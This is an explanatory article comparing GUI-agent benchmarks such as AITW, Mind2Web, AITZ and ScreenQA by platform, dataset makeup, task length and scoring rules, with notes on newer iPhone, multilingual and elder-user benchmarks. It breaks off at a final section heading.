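# Benchmarks for smartphone and web GUI agents: how AITW, Mind2Web, AITZ and ScreenQA differ in platform, task length and grading

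## What the four datasets are and how a GUI agent is tested

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by tapping, typing and scrolling in a graphical user interface, the screen of buttons, menus and text fields that a person would use. For example, if a user asks it to turn on airplane mode, it finds the right page of the phone's settings and flips the switch. Many apps have no programming interface that would let other software do the same job, but a GUI agent can in principle operate them through the screen. It could help people who cannot use a touchscreen because of a disability or because they are driving or cooking.

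Researchers compare these agents, and the models inside them, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Android in the Wild (AITW), Mind2Web, Android in the Zoo (AITZ) and ScreenQA are four public datasets often used as benchmarks. AITW and AITZ contain recorded phone tasks, Mind2Web contains recorded website tasks, and ScreenQA contains questions about single phone screenshots. Papers often report scores on these datasets side by side, although the four measure different things.

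### The loop of a GUI agent

One of the tasks that Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Android in the Wild*, use as an example is "show my schedule for next week in Google Calendar". An agent might handle it like this:

1. The agent receives the instruction and a picture of the home screen. It taps the Calendar icon.
2. The app opens, and the agent receives the new screen. It selects the week view.
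3. The screen now shows the current week. The agent swipes to the next one.
4. The right week is on the screen, and the agent declares the task complete.

A GUI agent receives a user's request and a screen, takes an action, and sees the next screen, repeating this until it stops. In *Android in the Zoo*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) write this loop as a policy, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, h_{t-1}, u)$. This is the probability that the agent takes action $a_t$ at time $t$, given the current screenshot $o_t$, the user's request $u$ and the history $h_{t-1}$ of all earlier screens and actions.

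The agent has to look at the screen again after every action because it cannot know in advance what the next screen will contain. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in their survey *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation*, give the example of an agent ordering a latte in the Starbucks app, where the display depends on network delays, current promotions and the page the user last visited. They therefore treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for making a series of decisions while seeing only part of the situation. A wrong tap also affects later steps, because it takes the agent to a screen it did not want and the agent has to find its way back.

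Some newer agents follow this loop less strictly. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MAI-UI team, describes an agent that can issue several actions after viewing the screen once and can mix clicks with typed system commands. On desktop computers, more than 40% of its outputs are batches of this kind. AITW, Mind2Web and AITZ use an earlier design that pairs each screen with exactly one action.

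In these datasets, an *episode* is one recorded attempt at one task, from the instruction to the last action. A *step* is one screen together with the one action taken on it. The calendar task is therefore an episode of three steps, or four counting the closing declaration. The *reference action* is the action the human demonstrator took at a step, which tests built on recordings use as the correct answer.

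### Screens as pictures and as trees

An agent can receive the screen as a screenshot, a structured description, or both. On Android, the structured description is the *view hierarchy*, a tree of the elements in an app's layout, with the text, type and position of each. Android Developers' *Layouts in views* explains that a layout consists of View objects, such as buttons and pieces of text, inside invisible ViewGroup containers that arrange them.

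Web pages have a counterpart in the *Document Object Model*, or DOM. It is a tree that a browser builds from a page's HTML and uses to display the page, according to *Document Object Model (DOM)* on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers. From the DOM, the browser derives an *accessibility tree* for screen readers and other assistive software. MDN's *Accessibility tree* lists four properties for its entries: name, description, role and state. A tick box on a login page might have the name "Remember me", the role of a checkbox and the state "unchecked".

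With a tree, the agent does not have to recognise a button from its pixels, but a tree is not always available. Rawles and colleagues point out that on Android, only apps registered as accessibility tools can read the view hierarchy, which leaves out the contents of web pages embedded in an app.

Whichever record the agent gets, it must translate an instruction such as "Open the shopping cart" into a pair of coordinates or one element in the tree. This is called *grounding*, and an agent can fail at it even when it has chosen the right next step. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *MIND2WEB*, found that their models did about equally badly on unfamiliar websites whether or not they had trained on the same kind of site. They suggest that language models may already be able to break a web task into sensible stages, and that the difficulty is in matching each stage to the right element on a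 page with an unfamiliar design.

### Offline tests and live tests

An *offline test* uses stored screens, so no phone or website executes the agent's actions. The tester gives the agent the recorded screen from step 1, compares the predicted action with the reference action, and moves on to the recorded screen from step 2 whatever the agent predicted. If the agent opens Gmail instead of Calendar at the first step, it loses the point for that step but still begins the second step in Calendar, because the human demonstrator opened Calendar. In Mind2Web, the agent also receives the demonstrator's correct earlier actions as its history. The natural metric for such a test is *step accuracy*, the share of steps at which the agent's action counts as correct.

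In a *live test*, which papers often call an online test, the agent acts in a real app or website, and a person or program then checks the outcome. The natural measure is the *task success rate*, the share of whole tasks that the agent completed.

The standard tests on AITW, Mind2Web and AITZ are all offline. Rawles and colleagues explain that a running phone generally gives no signal that a task has succeeded. People can watch the agent and judge, but this takes constant attention and they make errors. Comparing the agent's actions with a recording takes less work and anyone can repeat it, but they write that this comes "at the expense of accuracy". Accuracy suffers mostly on tasks with more than one right path. For example, pressing the phone's own back button often does the same thing as pressing the back arrow inside an app, but a comparison based on where the finger landed treats the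 two as different actions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in Mind2Web, where an unrecorded action makes the whole task fail even if it would have worked on the real site.

### Where the datasets come from

Google researchers released AITW in July 2023 because they thought existing datasets were too small and relied too much on tree descriptions of the screen. MoTIF, the largest earlier set of phone demonstrations with high-level goals, had 4,707 demonstrations. AITW records screens as images and has 715,142 episodes, in which people followed 30,378 different instructions on emulated Android phones. The researchers also divided the data to test how agents handle apps, instructions and Android versions that were absent from their training. The total number of episodes is a little misleading, because about 87% of them come from the part of the dataset that covers Google's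 own apps, which has just 306 distinct instructions.

Mind2Web appeared a month earlier, in June 2023, from a team at Ohio State University. Its tasks take place on websites in a browser rather than on a phone. The team wanted an agent that could work on any website, whereas earlier datasets used simplified imitations or covered only a few real sites. Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks on 137 real sites, from travel and shopping to public information. Paid workers proposed and demonstrated the tasks, and the researchers checked every demonstration. Each recorded action consists of a page element and an operation (click, type or select an option). Finding the right element is hard because the pages contain 1,135 elements on average, against 28 in MiniWoB++, an older benchmark built from simplified pages. Three separate groups of test tasks measure how an agent handles new tasks on familiar sites, unfamiliar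 sites, and subject areas missing from its training.

AITZ, released in March 2024 by Fudan University and Huawei, is a cleaned and annotated sample of AITW. Zhang and colleagues found that in 13 of the 15 AITW episodes for an instruction to check the Spotify app's settings, the demonstrator never opened Spotify. They then drew 7,180 episodes from AITW and had ten annotators check whether each one completed its task. Only 5,147 passed, and 28% failed. The sample was not random, so this figure does not estimate the error rate in AITW as a whole. These failures do show that an agent can be right when it disagrees with an AITW reference action.

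The team selected one passing episode for each instruction, which left 2,504 episodes with 18,643 steps. (The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 18,643 as the number of demonstrations, which makes AITZ look more than seven times its real size.) AITZ was also meant to add explanations, because an agent can learn little about what its earlier taps achieved from a history of entries like "click on (0.17, 0.89)". It adds written descriptions of the screen, the reasoning behind the next action, the action itself and its result. OpenAI's GPT-4V drafted these texts and human annotators checked them.

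ScreenQA is the only one of the four datasets that gives a model no task to carry out. It tests whether the model can answer questions about a single screenshot. *ScreenQA* (Hsiao, Zubach and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper since revised with results from 2024 models, presents 85,984 questions about 35,352 screenshots from RICO, a 2017 collection of Android app screens. A typical question is "What's the temperature on Saturday?", and annotators had to avoid questions that call for counting or calculation. Nearly 10% of the questions have no answer on the screen, which tests whether a model reports that the answer is missing. The dataset was meant to fill a gap between datasets about single interface components, such as icons, and datasets about completing whole tasks. An agent has to read the screen before it acts, and one that misreads a departure time may book the wrong flight. However,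 even a score of 100% on ScreenQA would not show that a model can perform actions such as tapping.

| Dataset | Platform | Size | Average steps | Interface record | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITW | Android apps, and websites on the phone | 715,142 episodes | 6.5 | Screenshots, with text and icons detected from the image | Share of actions that match the reference action |
| Mind2Web | Websites in a browser | 2,350 tasks | 7.3 | Page snapshots, including HTML and DOM | Share of steps with the right element and operation; share of tasks with every step right |
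| AITZ | Android apps, and websites on the phone | 2,504 episodes | 7.5 | Screenshots, with written descriptions | Share of actions that match the reference action; how far the agent gets before its first error |
| ScreenQA | Screenshots of Android apps | 85,984 questions | None: one question, one screenshot | Screenshots; annotators used view hierarchies to mark the answers | Exact match with an accepted answer; F1, which gives credit for partial overlap |

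### Why the rows do not form a ranking

The first published results can't be used to rank the models or to tell whether websites are harder than phones, because the models and the rules for what counts as correct differ. ScreenAI, a Google model trained further on ScreenQA, gave an exactly matching short answer to 90.7% of the questions, a test that involves no agent. The best agent in the AITW paper matched 73.1% of the reference actions on the standard test. On Mind2Web, the best model got 52.0% of steps right on familiar websites.

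The same model's score on one dataset can differ greatly depending on whether steps or whole tasks are counted. The Mind2Web model that got 52.0% of steps right completed only 5.2% of tasks, because one wrong step makes the task a failure.

Scores with the same name can also be hard to compare. *GUICrafter* (2026), a paper on training GUI agents from screenshots, reports a "step success rate" for both Mind2Web and AITW. On Mind2Web, a step succeeds only if the agent picks an acceptable element and the right operation. Under AITW's original rule, a tap can count as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen from the recorded tap, regardless of which element is there. For AndroidWorld, a live test on Android, the paper reports the share of whole episodes completed. A fair comparison requires testing both agents on the same portion of the same dataset, with the same scoring rule.

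The same caution applies to the newest results. In July 2026 Alibaba's team reported that Qwen-UI-Agent completed 92.2% of tasks on MobileWorld-Real, a live test with more than 400 tasks on physical phones. That score is close to ScreenAI's 90.7% on ScreenQA, but ScreenQA tests short answers about a still image rather than tasks completed on a working phone.

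## Platforms, apps and languages covered

The four datasets cover only Android screens and websites that are popular in the United States, with instructions and questions in English. None of the screens was captured during someone's personal use of a phone or browser. Results can therefore support claims about English-language tasks that involve little personal data, on Android or American websites, but not about how well agents handle an iPhone, a website in Amharic or an inbox with ten years of email. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have begun to test such cases, and agents often do worse on them.

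### AITW: emulated phones and mostly Google apps

Rawles and colleagues collected AITW by hiring contractors to carry out randomly chosen instructions on emulated phones. The emulators ran Android 10 to 13 and mostly imitated Google Pixel phones, from the Pixel 2 XL to the Pixel 6. Each episode began on a random screen, so the contractors often had to navigate to the right app first. The researchers wrote some of the instructions, took others from Pixel help pages and generated more with a language model.

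The contractors who recorded AITW used an emulator, so they clicked with a mouse instead of touching a screen. They typed into a separate text field because the researchers did not allow the on-screen keyboard. They could also press a button to declare a task impossible. The researchers give the example "turn on flashlight", which is impossible on an emulator because it has no flashlight. Nearly all real phones have one, so an agent trained on AITW might learn to refuse a request that it could fulfil.

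The recordings cover 159 apps and at least 198 websites. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileBench-OL*, a benchmark of Chinese apps, list AITW with 357 apps, but that number is the apps and websites added together. AITW has five parts, which differ greatly in size:

| Part of AITW | Tasks | Episodes | Share of episodes | Distinct instructions | Episodes in AITZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOGLEAPPS | Gmail, Calendar, Photos, Settings and other Google apps | 625,542 | 87.5% | 306 | 242 |
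| INSTALL | Installing and removing apps, logging in, recovering passwords | 25,760 | 3.6% | 688 | 420 |
| WEBSHOPPING | Searching and filling carts on shopping websites | 28,061 | 3.9% | 13,473 | 519 |
| GENERAL | Questions to look up, and other apps and websites | 9,476 | 1.3% | 545 | 479 |
| SINGLE | Short stretches of longer recordings, mostly shopping | 26,303 | 3.7% | 15,366 | 844 |
| Total | | 715,142 | 100% | 30,378 | 2,504 |

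GOOGLEAPPS has about 2,000 episodes for each instruction, while WEBSHOPPING has about two. The contractors produced SINGLE by watching finished episodes and describing short segments of them, for example as "add item to cart". Nearly all of these segments come from WEBSHOPPING, so SINGLE also deals mainly with shopping. Together, the two parts contain about 95% of AITW's distinct instructions but less than 8% of its episodes.

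Many of the shopping instructions are also near copies of one another. Zhang and colleagues found that 507 instructions follow six Amazon templates, such as adding a product to the cart or emptying the cart first. They found similar templates for Best Buy, eBay, Costco and Walmart. INSTALL covers 88 apps, but many of its tasks end at the app store or a login page, so they show little of what the app is for.

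Because of this imbalance, an overall AITW score depends on how the parts are combined. Rawles and colleagues score each part separately and take the unweighted average, so Google apps count for a fifth of the result. If they had pooled all episodes, Google apps would have dominated it. The step accuracy of Rawles and colleagues' best agent ranged from 63.7% on GENERAL to 80.3% on SINGLE, so the choice of parts can also change a score by several points.

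Repetition makes the Google tasks easier, because the agent saw many demonstrations of a few tasks and had trouble with requests unlike them. On GOOGLEAPPS, it matched 75.7% of reference actions when training and test episodes could share an instruction, but 48.4% when the researchers kept the test instructions' sentence patterns out of training. The same change made little difference on WEBSHOPPING, where the agent scored 68.5% and 69.5%.

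All AITZ screens come from AITW, but averages over the two datasets cover different mixes of tasks. Zhang and colleagues took at most five episodes for each Google instruction and spread the shopping tasks over different shops and products. Google apps make up only about 10% of the episodes they kept. AITZ covers just over 70 apps and, like AITW, is limited to English instructions and emulated phones.

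### Mind2Web: popular American websites without their interruptions

For Mind2Web, Deng and colleagues divided five broad subjects (travel, shopping, services, entertainment and information) into 31 narrower ones. For each, they chose three to five sites from a ranking of the most popular in the US, leaving out those that their recording software could not access properly. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace then proposed tasks for the sites. They were shown ten examples written by ChatGPT for inspiration but were not allowed to copy them. The researchers stopped offering a site once it had about 20 tasks, so no site dominates Mind2Web as Google apps dominate AITW.

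Workers first practised each Mind2Web task on the real site, closing any pop-ups and solving any CAPTCHAs, then returned to the homepage and recorded a demonstration. The researchers wanted the recordings to contain only the actions the task required, though they acknowledge that interruptions are a significant part of the real web. An agent can therefore do well on Mind2Web without handling pop-ups such as cookie notices.

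The workers used anonymous accounts that the researchers supplied. For actions that would affect other people, such as posting a comment or booking an appointment, they used a "fake click", which the software recorded but did not carry out. The dataset therefore has no record of how a site would have responded to these actions, such as by rejecting a booking because the slot had just been taken.

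Deng and colleagues checked 2,411 Mind2Web recordings, discarded 61, and changed the task description in 390 of the remaining 2,350, about one in six, to fit the recorded actions better. This makes grading fairer, since an agent should not lose points over a detail the instruction left out, but it also makes the instructions more exact than many people's requests would be. They warn that the sites are mostly in English and meant for American users, and that Mechanical Turk workers may be better than average at using the web.

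### ScreenQA: why so many login pages

ScreenQA takes all its screenshots from Rico, a 2017 collection. Hsiao and colleagues started with about 66,000 distinct screenshots and had 27 annotators filter them. The researchers removed about 11,000 from apps in languages other than English, as well as screenshots that did not match their view hierarchies, which left about 51,000. The annotators found nothing interesting to ask about some 15,000 of those.

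Rico's makers collected the screenshots by opening newly installed apps and exploring them without logging in. Many apps ask new users to log in before showing anything else, so the exploration often ended at the login page. These pages show little information besides the app's name, an email field and the login options. Annotators had to ask about what was on the screen, which Hsiao and colleagues say raised the share of questions about such things. The app's name is the subject of 10.4% of all questions, compared with 9.4% for dates and times and 3.4% for prices.

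A newly installed app without an account also has no message history, past orders or saved addresses. ScreenQA can still test whether a model can find a price or a setting on a screen, but it is a much weaker test of reading the screens people see after using an app for a year. App design has changed since 2017 as well.

### From Android to the iPhone

Agents can perform worse on a newer version of Android than the ones they were trained on. Rawles and colleagues trained their best agent on Android 10 to 12, and on Android 13 it matched 63.2% of reference actions, compared with 73.1% on the standard test. It matched 59.7% on apps and websites absent from training. The agent was a small 2023 model trained only on AITW, so current models may well adapt better.

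Models still do much worse on iPhones than on Android phones. Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on three live benchmarks in the Apple paper *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, UINavBench has 116 in 36 real iPhone apps, and iOSWorld has 133 in 26 imitation iPhone apps.

| Model | AndroidWorld | UINavBench | iOSWorld |
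|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 60.8% | 32.4% | 39.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 57.8% | 28.4% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.1% | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 46.6% | 11.0% | not tested |

This comparison of the two systems is imperfect because the tasks and grading differ. AndroidWorld uses a program to check the state of the phone, while the two iPhone benchmarks rely on an AI model's judgement. Duan and colleagues accept that the iPhone tasks may simply be harder, but they think part of the gap likely comes from training data. Large public Android datasets, including AITW, are probably in the models' training data, whereas public iPhone data is scarce. If this explanation is right, the choice of platform in 2023 has affected what agents can do as well as what researchers can measure.

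Some skill carries over from iPhone to Android. Duan and colleagues trained a small model by having it practise only on live iPhone apps, and its success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 4.7% to 32.8%. The model had seen some Android recordings earlier in training, but the 4.7% already includes any benefit from those. An Android score is therefore some evidence of how well an agent will do on iPhones, but not a reason to expect the same score there.

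### iOSWorld: a phone with an owner

iOSWorld also addresses the lack of personal data. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, built 26 iPhone apps and filled them with the life of one fictional user, Jordan Avery, who works in San Francisco and is training for a half marathon. The data connects across apps. A Chipotle order in the food delivery app appears as a charge in the banking app and as a receipt in the mail app.

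Of the 133 tasks, 27 use a single app and 60 require the agent to carry information across two to eight apps. The other 46 depend on unstated patterns in Jordan's data. In one, the agent must work out Jordan's most common route in the ride-hailing app and then order a ride along it. AITW, Mind2Web and AITZ have no tasks of this kind because they have no owner whose habits an agent could discover.

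Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 52% of tasks when it received both screenshots and the accessibility tree. From screenshots alone it completed 26%, and the five leading commercial models in the test all scored between 20% and 29%. Jang and colleagues consider the screenshot scores a better guide to what a product could do today, because the tree comes from an Apple developer tool that needs a Mac and isn't available to an agent on a customer's phone. Duan and colleagues later measured 39.5% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, also from screenshots, but they paired it with a second model for grounding.

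With screenshots alone, Opus completed 70% of the single-app tasks but only 9% of those about Jordan's habits. Much of the trouble was in getting from one app to another rather than in making sense of personal data. These tasks involve 4.4 apps on average, so the agent has to keep switching between them. With the tree, the agent also gained a command that opens an app directly, and its score on these tasks rose to 54%. Jang and colleagues looked at the 26 tasks of all kinds that Opus failed from screenshots but passed with the tree. About 70% of the failed attempts went wrong on the home screen or while switching apps.

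iOSWorld has narrow coverage of its own, with one invented user and no real apps. Imitation apps are practical because the researchers can reset them to the same state before every test, which is difficult with a real bank account. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios*, did something similar for Android with seven apps for messaging, food delivery, travel booking and other services, all running on their own servers. But an imitation can also mislead an agent. Duan and colleagues saw theirs search for one of iOSWorld's invented apps, find a real app with the same name and try to install it from the App Store.

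Personal tasks can also require information that isn't on the phone. *iPrefBench* (2026) uses iOSWorld's apps and lets the agent ask a simulated Jordan questions. Jordan's replies draw on a profile of preferences and habits that the agent can't see.

### Other languages

Models with similar scores in English can differ much more in other languages. *LoWAgent* (2026) compares web agents' accuracy in English with their accuracy in Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 86.4% in English and 79.1% in Amharic, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 85.3% and 68.7%. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy fell by 8.9 to 15.6 percentage points, depending on the language, and the open-source models lost considerably more than the commercial ones.

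*MPR-GUI* (2025) tests how well models read and reason about screens in English, Chinese, French, Russian, Japanese and Thai. It uses matching screenshots in all six languages, from both iPhones and Android phones, so if a model scores lower in Thai, the cause is more likely to be the language than a harder screen. Rawles and colleagues suggest translating AITW's instructions as a possible extension, but that would not allow this comparison because the recorded screens would stay the same.

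### ElderBench: how people actually ask

Speakers of the same language also phrase their requests differently. For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people aged 59 to 84 in several parts of China about what they did on their phones, where they had difficulties and what they would want an agent to do. The researchers gave no sample wording, and the interviews produced 249 usable tasks in 20 Android apps.

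The researchers classed only 18% of these requests as clear and explicit. The largest group, 38%, left out information the agent needed. Another 19% were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", where the speaker wants the agent to turn up the volume. In 13% the speaker referred to something on the screen, as in "Add this number to the blacklist", and the remaining 12% contained hesitations or self-corrections. The researchers found no indirect requests, vague references or self-corrections in the instructions of MobileWorld, an Android benchmark.

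Gemini-3-Flash did best of the nine models tested, completing 49.8% of the tasks, but the nine did not include the strongest models of 2026. It completed 70% of the 130 tasks in live apps and 28% of the 119 tasks on recorded screens.

A second experiment gives better evidence about wording. Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 of the requests as short, direct instructions and kept the tasks, phones and apps the same. AutoGLM, an agent made for phones, completed 37 tasks with the original wording and 61 with the new wording. Qwen3-VL-Flash, a general model that can read images, went from 23 to 46. An agent may therefore score far higher on tidy benchmark instructions than on the same tasks in its users' own words.

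The experiment does not show that age is the reason, because Zhan and colleagues compared older people's speech with sentences written by benchmark designers and did not interview younger people, who may well leave out just as much. The rewriting also helped with requests that were already clear, on which AutoGLM's successes rose from 5 to 9 out of 18. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the agents performing better with a certain style of command, or from chance.

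The researchers attributed 36 of AutoGLM's 63 failures in live apps to misunderstanding what the user wanted or attempting something impossible in the app, and only two to a misplaced tap or a badly formed action. AITW and Mind2Web rarely test for the most common kind of error found here because they mostly supply explicit instructions.

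## How many steps a task takes

The published average lengths of the recorded tasks are similar: 6.5 steps in AITW, 7.3 in Mind2Web and 7.5 in AITZ. These averages are not closely comparable, because the same task can take about twice as many steps in AITW as in Mind2Web, and AITW's published totals give an average of 8.0 rather than 6.5. ScreenQA has no such average because each question concerns one screen and requires no action. Length matters because one wrong step usually makes the whole task a failure.

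### What counts as a step

While contractors recorded AITW, software logged their mouse actions ten times a second. Rawles and colleagues then merged each press and release into a single gesture. A tap or a swipe of any length is therefore one step, so swiping three times to reach the bottom of a page takes three steps. Typing is a separate step, as is pressing Home, Back or Enter. Declaring the task complete or impossible at the end also counts as a step.

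In Mind2Web, Deng and colleagues count hovering over an element or pressing Enter as a click, and they include no action for scrolling or declaring the task finished. Workers closed pop-ups before recording, so closing them adds no steps. The researchers later deleted unnecessary steps from 187 demonstrations.

The two datasets also treat typing differently. An AITW typing action contains only the text, so the contractor usually has to tap the search box first. In Mind2Web, the choice of box is part of the typing action. An invented errand, putting a phone charger in a shopping cart, shows how these differences add up:

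| What the person does | Steps in AITW | Steps in Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the shop's website | 1 or more | 0 (the task starts there) |
| Closes a pop-up | 1 | 0 |
| Taps the search box and types "phone charger" | 2 | 1 |
| Presses Enter | 1 | 1 |
| Swipes or scrolls down the results | 1 | 0 |
| Opens a product page | 1 | 1 |
| Adds the charger to the cart | 1 | 1 |
| Declares the task complete | 1 | 0 |
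| Total | at least 9 | 4 |

An agent can fail a task because it doesn't correctly declare the task finished. Zhang and colleagues tested CogAgent, a model built for operating interfaces, on AITZ without training it further. It got 44.5% of all steps right but only 4.8% of the final stop actions. If a task counted as complete only when every step was right, CogAgent could complete at most about 5% of the tasks, even if all its taps and typing were correct. This weakness would not show up on Mind2Web because its tasks have no stop action.

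### Recomputing the averages

Rawles and colleagues published the number of screens and episodes in each part of AITW, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for AITZ. Dividing screens by episodes gives the average episode length if each screen comes with one action.

| Part | AITW | AITZ training set | AITZ test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOGLEAPPS | 7.8 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| INSTALL | 9.7 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
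| WEBSHOPPING | 13.0 | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| GENERAL | 9.0 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| SINGLE | 3.3 | 3.1 | no episodes |
| All parts | 8.0 | 7.0 | 9.3 |

AITW has 5,689,993 screens in 715,142 episodes, or 8.0 per episode. The AITW paper reports an average of 6.5 steps without explaining why, and no simple adjustment produces that number. Leaving out the closing declaration removes one step per episode and gives 7.0. Leaving out SINGLE gives 8.1, and weighting the five parts equally gives 8.6. The 6.5 may come from an earlier version of the data, or it may be a mistake. The paper also gives two averages for the older MoTIF dataset, 4.5 in a table and 6.5 in the text, so a mix-up between the two datasets is possible.

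AITW's average of 8.0 steps per task, calculated from its totals, is the better number to compare with AITZ, whose published average of 7.5 roughly matches the 7.4 calculated from its totals. AITZ's tasks are one step longer than AITW's by the published averages, but about half a step shorter by the totals.

An overall average also doesn't show how widely task length varies. About 90% of AITW episodes take between 2 and 16 steps. Even the tasks in SINGLE, which Rawles and colleagues call "single-step", average 3.3 screens. SINGLE tasks make up a third of AITZ's episodes but less than 4% of AITW's.

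AITZ's training set contains all of the SINGLE episodes, which is why training episodes average 7.0 steps and test episodes average 9.3. Without SINGLE, the training average would be 9.8. The published average of 7.5 steps therefore understates the length of the tasks agents are tested on.

### Different averages for the same dataset

Papers that introduce a dataset usually compare it with earlier ones, and their comparison tables do not always agree:

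| Dataset | Deng and colleagues | Rawles and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGIF | not listed | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta-GUI | 4.3 | not listed | 5.3 |
| MoTIF | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| MiniWoB++ | 3.6 | 2.3 | not listed |

UGIF is a set of 523 phone tasks taken from Google's help pages, such as blocking calls from unknown numbers. *UGIF* (Venkatesh, Talukdar and Narayanan, 2022) describes how annotators carried out the tasks but gives no average length. The annotators' possible actions included noting that the task was complete. If Zhang and colleagues counted this note as a step and Rawles and colleagues did not, that would explain the gap between their averages of 6.3 and 5.3 steps, but neither paper confirms it.

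Meta-GUI is a dataset of conversations in which a user asks for something on a phone and then adds or changes requests. *META-GUI* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 5.3 images, not actions, per turn, where a turn is one message from the user and the system's response. The 4.3 given by Deng and colleagues may be the number of moves between 5.3 screens, though they do not say how they got it.

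Neither number matches the totals Sun and colleagues report for Meta-GUI, which are 18,337 actions in 4,684 turns, or 3.9 per turn, including an "end" action that closes each turn. The turns make up 1,125 conversations, which average 16.3 actions each. Deng and colleagues count the conversations as tasks but give an average length that fits only a single turn. A reader could therefore think Meta-GUI's tasks are shorter than Mind2Web's, although a user's full request in Meta-GUI may take more than twice as many actions as a Mind2Web task.

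### From step accuracy to task success

A simple calculation shows why length matters so much. Suppose an agent has the same probability $p$ of getting each step right, and its success at one step has no bearing on the next. It gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$. For a task of $n$ steps, the probability of getting all of them right is

$$P(\text{task success}) = p^n.$$

An agent that gets 90% of steps right would complete 73% of three-step tasks, 48% of seven-step tasks and 25% of thirteen-step tasks. To complete half of the thirteen-step tasks, it would need to get about 95% of steps right. An agent with the same step accuracy on SINGLE and WEBSHOPPING would therefore complete far fewer tasks on WEBSHOPPING.

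The formula applies to scores that require every step to be right, such as Mind2Web's task success rate. AITZ's "goal progress" score is more lenient because it measures how far the agent gets before its first error. Meta-GUI offers a second test of the formula because Sun and colleagues count a turn as complete only if every action in it is correct. The predictions in the table below use Mind2Web's average of 7.3 steps per task and the 4.0 actions per turn in Meta-GUI's test set.

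| Dataset and model | Step accuracy | Predicted success | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, Flan-T5-XL | 52.0% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Mind2Web, Flan-T5-L | 50.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Meta-GUI, LayoutLMv2 | 64.5% | 17% | 37% |
| Meta-GUI, m-BASH | 82.7% | 47% | 57% |

The formula predicts that Flan-T5-XL, the largest model Deng and colleagues fine-tuned, would complete about two of the 252 test tasks on familiar websites, but it completed 13. The smaller Flan-T5-L completed 18 despite a slightly lower step accuracy. The five-task difference may be chance, but it shows that a model with higher step accuracy does not always complete more tasks.

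All four predictions are too low. One reason is that tasks vary in length, and the short ones account for most of the successes. Suppose a model gets 52% of steps right. If every task took seven steps, it would complete 1% of them. If half took three steps and half took eleven, the average would still be seven, but the model would complete about 7%, because it would succeed at 14% of the short tasks and almost none of the long ones.

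Errors also cluster in certain tasks. A model may perform well on one website and poorly on another. If it got 72% of steps right on half of the tasks and 32% on the other half, its average would still be 52%. With seven steps per task, it would complete about 5% of all tasks, nearly all from the easier half. Deng and colleagues think that differences in website design are the main source of difficulty, which fits this explanation.

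Uneven accuracy within a task has the opposite effect. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting one step right and a 60% chance at the next, it gets both right 54% of the time. With a 75% chance at each, it would get both right 56% of the time. Rawles and colleagues found that their agent usually got many of the first steps right but made more errors later in an episode. That pattern alone would make the formula's predictions too high. Since the predictions for Mind2Web and Meta-GUI are too low, differences between tasks probably matter more in those two datasets.

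Raising step accuracy to the power of the number of steps gives only an approximate task success rate for Mind2Web. Deng and colleagues average step accuracy over tasks, so a short task counts as much as a long one, and the average of 7.3 steps covers the whole dataset, not just the 252 test tasks. The calculation also cannot give a live success rate, because step accuracy is measured on recordings, where the model always receives the correct earlier actions. In a live test, one mistake can lead to another, but the agent may also notice a mistake and go back.

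### Longer tasks in newer benchmarks

Newer datasets do not all have longer tasks. Among recorded datasets from 2024, AndroidControl averages about five steps per task, while GUI Odyssey, whose tasks move between apps, averages 15.4. Live benchmarks are harder to compare because their tasks need not have a recorded sequence of steps, so the number of steps depends on the agent as well as the task.

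Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VenusBench-Mobile*, tested agents live on 149 main tasks in Android apps. They report how many tokens, the small units of text that language models process, each agent generated in total and per step. Dividing the total by the per-step figure gives the number of steps. If the totals cover the 149 main tasks, each agent averaged between 17 and 39 steps per task.

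| Agent | Estimated steps per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 17 | 6.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 20 | 36.9% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 37 | 15.4% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 39 | 12.8% |

These numbers are not directly comparable with AITW's average of 8.0, because that average comes from people who had been told to avoid unnecessary actions, whereas the VenusBench-Mobile estimates include detours and failed attempts. MAI-UI-8B took about twice as many steps as the combination of Gemini-3-Pro and UI-Venus-72B but completed about a third as many tasks. GUI-Owl-7B took the fewest steps and did worst, so a low count can mean either that an agent was efficient or that it gave up or stopped too early.

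Some VenusBench-Mobile tasks require more work than a typical recorded task. Gong and colleagues included tasks in which the agent must collect and compare information from many pages. In others, the agent needs extra steps to respond when the user changes the request partway through, or to recover from an incoming call or an app crash.

Long tasks also require memory, which $p^n$ does not account for. An agent comparing several documents must remember the first one while reading the last. Gong and colleagues rated each task by the memory it requires, and smaller models such as UI-Venus-7B and GUI-Owl-7B completed almost none of the most demanding ones. Such models could do well on short recorded tasks and still fail longer ones because they forget what they saw earlier.

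## How each dataset records the interface

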